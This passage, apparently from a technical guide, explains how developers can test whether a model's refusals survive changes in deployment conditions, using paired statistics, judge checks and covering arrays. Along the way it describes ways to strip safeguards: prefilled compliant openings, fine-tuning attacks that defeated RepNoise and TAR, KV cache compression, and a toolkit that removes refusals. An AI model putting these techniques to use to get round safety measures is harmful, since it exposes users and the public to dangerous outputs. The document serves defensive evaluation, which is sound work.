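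These methods will miss some assumptions until something goes wrong, so the developer also needs a way to receive reports from users and researchers and add the assumptions they reveal to the list.

### Who should see the list

The other objection is that a public register could help attackers. If the entry for prefill on the API is "none", anyone looking for harmful answers knows what to try first.

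The extra risk is fairly small for downloaded weights, because published studies already describe the main weaknesses and an attacker can test a copy privately as often as they like. Keeping the register secret would mostly disadvantage people who want to run the model safely. The objection is stronger for the app and the API, because the company may know of a weakness that outsiders haven't found, and it can often fix it before describing it.

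A sensible compromise is for the company to publish the conditions that users and programmers need to maintain, and withhold details of unfixed weaknesses on its own servers. But outsiders then can't tell whether the withheld details are dangerous or just embarrassing.

Embedded outside evaluators could check this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The four organizations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

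Such evaluators could read the full register, compare it with the company's logs and report whether the public version leaves out anything that users need. Under OpenAI's agreements, each evaluator works within an agreed scope, which would have to include the register. The right to redact also limits what the public learns, but an evaluator could still report how many rows a company had withheld and for how long.

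A small developer without an evaluator on site could give the register to a few outside researchers before release and set a date after which they can publish their findings. For the downloaded weights, that date should come before the release, because the developer can't recall the files afterwards.

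## How to test the assumptions before release

A developer with a register of candidate assumptions has to find out which ones the model's refusals depend on. The basic method is a paired comparison, in which the tester sends the same requests under the reference configuration and under one changed condition, then counts the outcomes that changed in each direction. Kaya's study of 4-bit copies is a good example to follow, because its design works equally well for testing a missing template or a new system prompt.

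### Designing the comparison

1. Choose a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and keep both the same throughout.
2. Fix the margin δ, the largest rise in the harmful-answer rate that the developer would accept.
3. Choose a control, meaning a change that should not affect safety.
4. Run every request under the reference configuration, the changed condition and the control.
5. Grade all the replies with the same judge, and check a sample by hand.
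6. Count the changed outcomes in each direction, separately for harmful and harmless requests.

A developer has to set the margin, meaning the largest acceptable rise in the rate of harmful answers, before seeing the results. Someone who has already seen a rise of 4 percentage points can easily decide that 5 is acceptable. Kaya used a margin of 5 points and kept a dated record of the planned tests. The right margin depends on the harm, so a developer may need more than one. Five more harmful answers per 100 requests might be tolerable for insults but not for weapons.

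The control shows how many outcomes change for no important reason. Kaya's control was an 8-bit copy. A test of a system prompt could use a reworded sentence about date formats as its control, and a test of an inference engine could use a restart. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) compares the effects of 8-bit and 4-bit formats with the drift caused by restarts, batching and a change of engine.

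Further training needs a different kind of control. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on ordinary questions with human-written answers, then repeated the training with the model's own answers to the same questions. The second model gave far fewer harmful answers, so most of the damage came from the new content rather than the training procedure.

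The choice of requests affects how much a test can detect. In one of the two models in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, the unquantized version had less than 70% confidence in its answer on 16.3% of the questions. Those questions accounted for 86% of the answers that changed under one 4-bit format and all of those that changed under one 8-bit format. These answers were not refusals, but if refusals follow the same pattern, a test made up of blatant requests will show few changes. Borderline requests alone aren't enough either, because the 4-bit format also changed 11 of the 18,125 answers in which the unquantized version had at least 90% confidence.

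The harmless requests in a test should resemble the harmful ones. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes FORTRESS, a test set of 500 harmful requests written by experts, each paired with a similar harmless one that a good model should answer. If a change makes the model refuse both requests in a pair, the model has become more cautious but no better at recognising harm.

### A worked example

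Suppose the developer of the invented 8-billion-parameter model wants to know whether a 4-bit copy still refuses. It sends 500 harmful requests to the original and to the copy:

| | Harmful answer from the copy | Safe reply from the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer from the original | 28 | 12 |
| Safe reply from the original | 30 | 430 |

The harmful-answer rate rises from 8.0% (40 of 500) to 11.6% (58 of 500). With a newly harmful outcomes, b newly safe ones and N requests, the shift and its standard error are

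d = (a − b) / N = (30 − 12) / 500 = 3.6 points

SE = √(a + b − (a − b)²/N) / N = √(42 − 0.648) / 500 ≈ 1.29 points.

The 95% interval is d ± 1.96 · SE, or about 1.1 to 6.1 points. It excludes zero, so the change is probably real. A second check uses only the 42 changed outcomes. If the copy were no more harmful than the original, each would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12 would happen only about 0.8% of the time.

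The result doesn't show whether the copy is acceptable. With a margin of 5 points, the true shift could be 2, which the developer would accept, or 6, which it wouldn't. Under Kaya's rule, two versions are equivalent only if the 90% interval lies entirely within the margin. Here that interval runs from 1.5 to 5.7, so the copy doesn't qualify. If the rates stayed the same, the developer would need about 1,150 requests to bring the upper end just below 5.

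Pairing makes the test more sensitive. If the developer had used a different set of 500 requests for each version and found the same two rates, the 95% interval would have run from −0.1 to 7.3, so the developer couldn't have ruled out chance.

Suppose an 8-bit control copy produces 20 newly harmful outcomes and 18 newly safe ones. That is almost as many changes as the 4-bit copy produced, but the rate moves by only 0.4 points. We therefore can't attribute all 30 failures to 4-bit rounding. Many of those requests were probably so close to the boundary between refusal and compliance that any small disturbance could change the outcome.

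A test can find no clear shift without showing that a condition is harmless. When Kaya supplied the opening of Llama-3.2-3B's reply, the judge model's labels gave a 90% interval of −3.0 to +3.0 points for the 4-bit copy, which is within the margin. Kaya's own labels gave a shift of only 0.7 points, but the interval ran from −9.1 to +10.7. Both intervals include zero, but only the judge's is narrow enough to support a claim that little changed.

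Testing many conditions also raises the chance of a false alarm. If none of the conditions matters, ten independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of producing at least one. Kaya used Holm's correction, which would require the strongest of ten results to have a p-value below 0.5%. The example's p-value of 0.8% is above that threshold. However, a developer has more to lose from dismissing a real weakness than from running a second test, so it should repeat the comparison on new requests.

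### Checking the judge

A judge that makes the same mistakes under both configurations still distorts the shift. If it catches a share s of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of safe replies, then

measured shift = (s − f) · true shift.

With s = 80% and f = 5%, a true shift of 4.8 points would appear as 3.6. A poor enough judge would hide the shift. If the judge made different mistakes under the two configurations, the measured shift could be too large or too small. For instance, broken text from a missing template can confuse a judge that does well on normal replies.

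Kaya's hand check is an efficient way to find such errors. It covered every pair of replies that the judge had labelled differently, plus 50 random pairs that the judge had labelled the same, 25 with both replies harmful and 25 with both safe. Kaya labelled them blind and in random order. In the worked example, this would mean reading 92 pairs instead of 500.

This saving makes the estimate less precise. Each of the 25 pairs from the large "both safe" group would stand for about 17 others, so a single missed harmful answer could change the estimate a lot. That is one reason Kaya's intervals from hand labels were so wide.

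Kaya decided beforehand to trust the judge only if its chance-corrected agreement with the human labels reached 0.60. Agreement was 0.50 and 0.52 on two of the three models, so Kaya gave priority to the human labels. For Qwen2.5-3B, the judge labeled 21.1% of the replies harmful and Kaya labeled 38.3% harmful.

A model's compliance with a harmful request doesn't show how harmful its reply is. Fraser and colleagues checked replies to requests for hate speech with a second tool that scores how toxic a text is. In one example, the main judge counted a small Llama model's reply as compliant, but the text was essentially harmless. A developer should therefore read some of the replies newly flagged as harmful before deciding what to do about them.

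### When a test finds no failures

Safety tests of strong models often find no harmful answers. If the true rate of harmful answers is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no failures in 300 trials, the rate could still be close to 1%.

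Claude Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 of Anthropic's harmful requests about elections. This is a good result, but alone it can't distinguish a failure rate of zero from one of 0.9%. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure.

Rerunning a test doesn't always produce independent evidence. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) tests a way of speeding up a model, in which a smaller model drafts tokens for the main one to check. Rerunning the tests with two different random seeds produced 24,036 replies, and all 12,018 comparisons between them matched exactly. This confirms that the software is repeatable, but a tester can't count the reruns as thousands of new trials.

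The paper also includes an example of a condition that turned out not to matter. Compressing the draft model to 4 bits left the replies identical. Switching to another 16-bit number format changed the text by 36–53% on the paper's measure, but the safety rates stayed the same. A developer who got results like these could mark the row as tested and move on.

### Why one run can mislead

The paired comparison treats each version of a model as fixed, but when the changed condition involves training, chance also affects which version the tester gets. Fraser and colleagues produced 150 fine-tuned checkpoints from two small open models and tested them on SORRY-Bench. For each set-up, they trained five versions that differed only in the random seed, which controls things like the order of the training examples.

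All the versions trained on human-written answers gave more harmful answers than the original, but the size of the increase was unclear. After four passes through one harmless dataset, one version of the small Llama model complied with 73% of the requests and another with 82%, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440. A company comparing two ways of protecting its model could easily mistake a gap like that for an improvement.

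The conclusions about temperature were even less stable. On average, the fine-tuned Llama models did worse at 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges for individual versions overlapped so much that a researcher who tested only one version might have found the opposite. For the Mistral models, temperature made no visible difference.

Claims about defences can fail in the same way. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined two methods meant to preserve a model's safeguards through fine-tuning. One of them, RepNoise, scrambles the model's internal representations of harmful material. Its developers had reported that a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

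Qi, Wei and colleagues reproduced the original result using the same model, code, data and grading. They then shuffled the training examples and ran the attack five times. At two of the training speeds, the worst run left the protected model almost as harmful as one with no defence. The other method, TAR, also failed under some random seeds. Small differences in the training set-up also changed its results, and a slightly different prompt template during testing altered the findings.

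When replies are sampled, repeating each request matters most if the tester needs to know how the model handles particular requests. In Larsen's tests of Llama-3.1-8B, the verdict on a single reply matched the verdict from many replies to the same request 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3% of the time at a temperature of 1.0. Larsen recommends one reply per request under greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at high ones.

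A developer who only wants the average rate should usually test more requests rather than repeat the same ones. Grading one reply to each of 1,500 requests gives a more precise average than grading three replies to each of 500. Repeating requests is better for finding the ones that fail occasionally, which a persistent user would discover.

Some of the instability comes from the judge. Larsen found that 32% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B received different labels across settings with one judge model and 27.3% with another. For Qwen2.5-7B under greedy decoding, at least 9 of the 81 unstable requests were unstable only because of the judge.

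### Conditions that change together

People who run a 4-bit copy at home may also drop the system prompt and raise the temperature. If the effects of two changes, A and B, simply add up, the tests of each one are enough to predict the combination. The difference from that prediction is the interaction,

I = R(A and B) − R(A) − R(B) + R(c₀).

Suppose the harmful-answer rate is 3% in the reference configuration, 6% without a system prompt and 5% with 4-bit weights. If the two effects simply add, making both changes should give 8%. If the tester measures 15%, the interaction is 7 points, and neither separate test would have revealed it.

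The largest study of quantization with temperature found little sign of this. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine models at three levels of precision and six temperatures from 0 to 1.0, with about 322,000 replies. Quantizing to 4 bits left the attack success rate the same or lower for seven of the nine models. For the weakest model, SmolLM3-3B, the rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

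The index of compound damage ranged from −0.195 to +0.045 and was mostly negative, so the two changes together usually did no more harm than the sum of their separate effects. Higher temperatures mainly made individual decisions less stable, and at a temperature of 1.0, 53% of one vulnerable model's decisions changed. The study did not test temperatures above 1.0, which some open-model users choose.

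Quantization seems to interact more with the opening of the reply. Kaya cites *Quantization Breaks the Format* (2026), in which Park, Kim and Lee tested models compressed as GGUF files by starting their replies with compliant text. At 2 bits, failures were concentrated in the smallest models.

Kaya's own tests show more directly that quantization and prefilling interact. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreak requests 10.3 points less often than the original when it wrote the whole reply. When Kaya started the replies to the same requests with a generic compliant opening (a prefill), the difference was only 1.3 points, which could be chance. The copy's extra caution apparently appeared only when it wrote its own first words, so a developer who tested it without a prefill would overestimate how cautious it would be with one.

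### Covering every pair

Testing all the combinations soon becomes impractical. If each of the five parts of the configuration has three possible settings, there are 3⁵ = 243 configurations. With 500 requests each, the developer would have to grade 121,500 replies.

Software testers have a method that needs fewer runs. According to JMP's *Overview of Covering Arrays*, most failures result from the interaction of a small number of components, so a tester can cover all the small combinations without trying every large one. NIST, the US standards institute, gives an example with four inputs that can each be 0 or 1. They have 16 combinations, but five well-chosen runs include every possible setting of every pair. The reduction is greater for larger problems. Colbourn's survey of these arrays shows 13 runs that include every setting of every three out of ten such inputs, which have 1,024 combinations.

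For the invented model, the three settings of each condition might be:

| Condition | 0 (reference) | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | The model's own | None | Another model's |
| History | Complete | Opening of reply supplied | Compacted |
| System prompt | The app's | None | A customer's |
| Decoding and serving | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 | Another engine |
| Weights | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |

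Eleven runs are enough to cover every pair. Each column below is one run:

| Condition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| History | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| System prompt | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Decoding and serving | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
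| Weights | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Run 1 is the reference configuration. Any two rows together contain all nine possible pairs of settings. For example, run 10 combines a missing system prompt with 4-bit weights.

That run also has a compacted history and a different engine, so the developer couldn't tell which change caused a bad result. The developer should first test each of the ten changed settings alone. With the ten new runs from the table and the reference, that makes 21 configurations, or 10,500 replies at 500 requests each. If a combined run does much worse than the single tests predict, the developer can test pairs of its changed settings separately.

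The method suits ordinary software better than chat models. A software bug usually either crashes the program or doesn't, but the effects of changes to a model's configuration can cancel out. If 4-bit rounding makes a model refuse more and a missing system prompt makes it refuse less, a run with both could look normal. The 11 runs also cover at most 110 of the 270 three-way combinations. Configurations that many customers will use, such as the app's actual set-up, should get their own test whether or not they appear in the table.

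### Tools

Developers can use existing tools for some of this. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeTune, a library for models that fine-tuning has made less likely to refuse harmful requests. It runs the same tests on a model before and after fine-tuning and averages the refusal rates on seven sets of harmful requests. It reports over-refusal separately, using harmless requests that sound alarming, so a model can't improve its main score by refusing those.

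SafeTune also includes four kinds of repair: editing the finished weights, changing the fine-tuning itself, training the model to forget harmful material, and adjusting its activations while it generates text. Editing the weights takes seconds but requires the original model for comparison. Changing the fine-tuning takes hours and requires the training data. Seth and colleagues warn against treating a higher refusal average as certification. Their tests use fixed decoding settings so that repairs can be compared fairly, which leaves developers to vary the other conditions themselves.

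To test the effects of deliberate tampering, auditors can use a toolkit from the research organisation FAR.AI, released in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025). It removes a model's refusals, either by fine-tuning or by suppressing the activations behind them, and measures what the model can then do. The researchers have tested the training code on models with up to 70 billion parameters and the evaluation code on models with up to 405 billion.

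The tool estimates effective dangerous capability as

accuracy on hazardous questions × rate of compliance with dangerous requests.

If a model answers 70% of the questions correctly but complies with only 5% of the requests, its score is the product, 3.5%. If removing its refusals raises compliance to 95%, the score rises to 66.5%, and the safety gap is the difference, 63 points. Dombrowski and colleagues found that this gap widened as models in the Llama 3 family grew, because larger models knew more.

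The score is only a rough measure of danger. Its accuracy component comes from multiple-choice questions, so a fully compliant model that guessed among four options would score 25% without knowing anything. Dombrowski and colleagues also acknowledge that their datasets are small and that the tool covers only two ways of removing safeguards.

Some tests are quick enough to repeat for every release. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou propose a 35-minute check for KV cache compression, a setting that many developers would not think to list. The KV cache stores intermediate results for earlier tokens while a model generates text, and several popular serving engines can compress it to save memory without changing the model's weights.

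In tests of 11 models on 1,894 prompts, strong compression of this store could remove refusals while barely changing ordinary quality measures. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 3%. The level at which refusals dropped sharply differed by four bits between model families, so a setting that is safe for one model may be unsafe for another.

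### What to do after a failed test

If a test shows too large a shift, or can't rule one out, the developer can enforce the condition, state it, retrain the model or accept the result.

Enforcing an assumption works best when the developer runs the servers. The service that runs Palmyra x6 adds a safety-related system message to every request. With that message, the model scored 67.0 out of 100 for safety on FORTRESS's harmful requests, compared with 58.4 for the base model, though some of the gain may come from other differences between the two models. Palmyra x6 also scored 96.4 for helpfulness on the harmless counterparts of those requests. Enforcement can also protect a behaviour without fixing the setting. For example, Howard and colleagues' method lets users choose a high temperature but keeps the refusals from greedy decoding.

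Stating the condition is weaker, because it depends on other people reading and following the advice. The statement is more useful if it includes a number. "Without the supplied template, harmful answers rose from 3% to 18% in our tests" gives a programmer more reason to care than "Use the supplied template." The statement should also name the exact files and versions that the developer tested.

Retraining is often the only way to make downloaded weights less dependent on a condition, but the average result can hide damage. If 5 of 100 safety examples get much worse and the other 95 stay the same, the average may still look acceptable. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, therefore limit the share of examples that get worse. For each safety example i, they compute Δᵢ, the rise in the loss on its safe reply since the start of fine-tuning, and require

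(1/n) · Σ 1[Δᵢ > τ] ≤ α,

where 1[…] counts an example as 1 if the condition inside is true and as 0 if it isn't. In their main experiments τ is 0.1 and α is 5%, so the probability of the safe reply may fall by more than about 10% in at most one example out of 20.

In practice, the software uses a smooth approximation of this count. When an ordinary training step would break the limit, it makes the smallest correction that avoids this. Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on three models with four to nine billion parameters, mixing harmful examples into the new data, and report that it outperformed existing defences. The limit applies only to the safety examples in the format used for training, so it would protect refusals of prompts without a template only if some of those examples also had no template.

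Retraining also changes the weights in the reference configuration. All the earlier results then describe a model the developer no longer plans to release, so the developer has to rerun the comparisons. A server-side restriction avoids most of that work.

Accepting the result can be reasonable if the shift is small, the possible harm is minor or few people will use the model under that condition. The developer should record the measured rate, the reason for accepting it and the date of the next test. In the worked example, the developer can't control which 4-bit copies people make, but it could publish one in a format that passes the test, state the measured rates for the format that failed, and accept that some people will use other copies.

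### Determined attackers

None of these tests shows the most a determined attacker can do. The paired comparison uses fixed requests and usually one try, while an attacker can search for the requests, settings and edits that work best. *TamperBench*, for instance, found settings that made every model it tested far more harmful.

Qi, Wei and colleagues distinguish between average-case safety (whether an ordinary user might remove a safeguard by accident) and worst-case security (whether any adversary could remove it). Paired comparisons mostly test average-case safety.

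Developers can still make limited claims about attackers. Qi, Wei and colleagues give the example of a household safe with a TL-15 rating, which certifies that it can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A developer could similarly claim that a hosted model withstood a named group of testers, with stated access, for a stated number of tries. The failure of RepNoise shows that such a claim can easily break down even within its stated limits, so testers should repeat the attack with different seeds and report the worst result as well as the average.

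### Training on the list

Another objection is that training on the listed conditions creates new assumptions. A model trained with its own template and with no template may learn to refuse only in those two cases. Jiang and colleagues saw something close to this with Vicuna. A short round of adversarial training made the model much safer without control tokens but helped little under ChatML.

The developer can check whether safety training generalizes by keeping some settings out of it. For example, it could train with the model's own template and with no template, and use another model's template only for testing. If refusals improve there too, the model has probably learned something more general than the two formats it saw.

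Developers also need to repeat the test on new requests. On the first 200 jailbreak requests that Kaya tried, the 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B appeared to comply much more often than the original. On 400 new requests, the rise was only 3.8 points and no longer significant after correction. If a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes one fixed set of requests, the result will also be partly specific to that set.

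Each held-out setting can be used for only one round of testing. If the model fails under another model's template and the developer retrains it in response, that template has influenced the training, so the next test needs a different one. An outside evaluator could help by choosing the held-out settings and requests and withholding them until training is finished.
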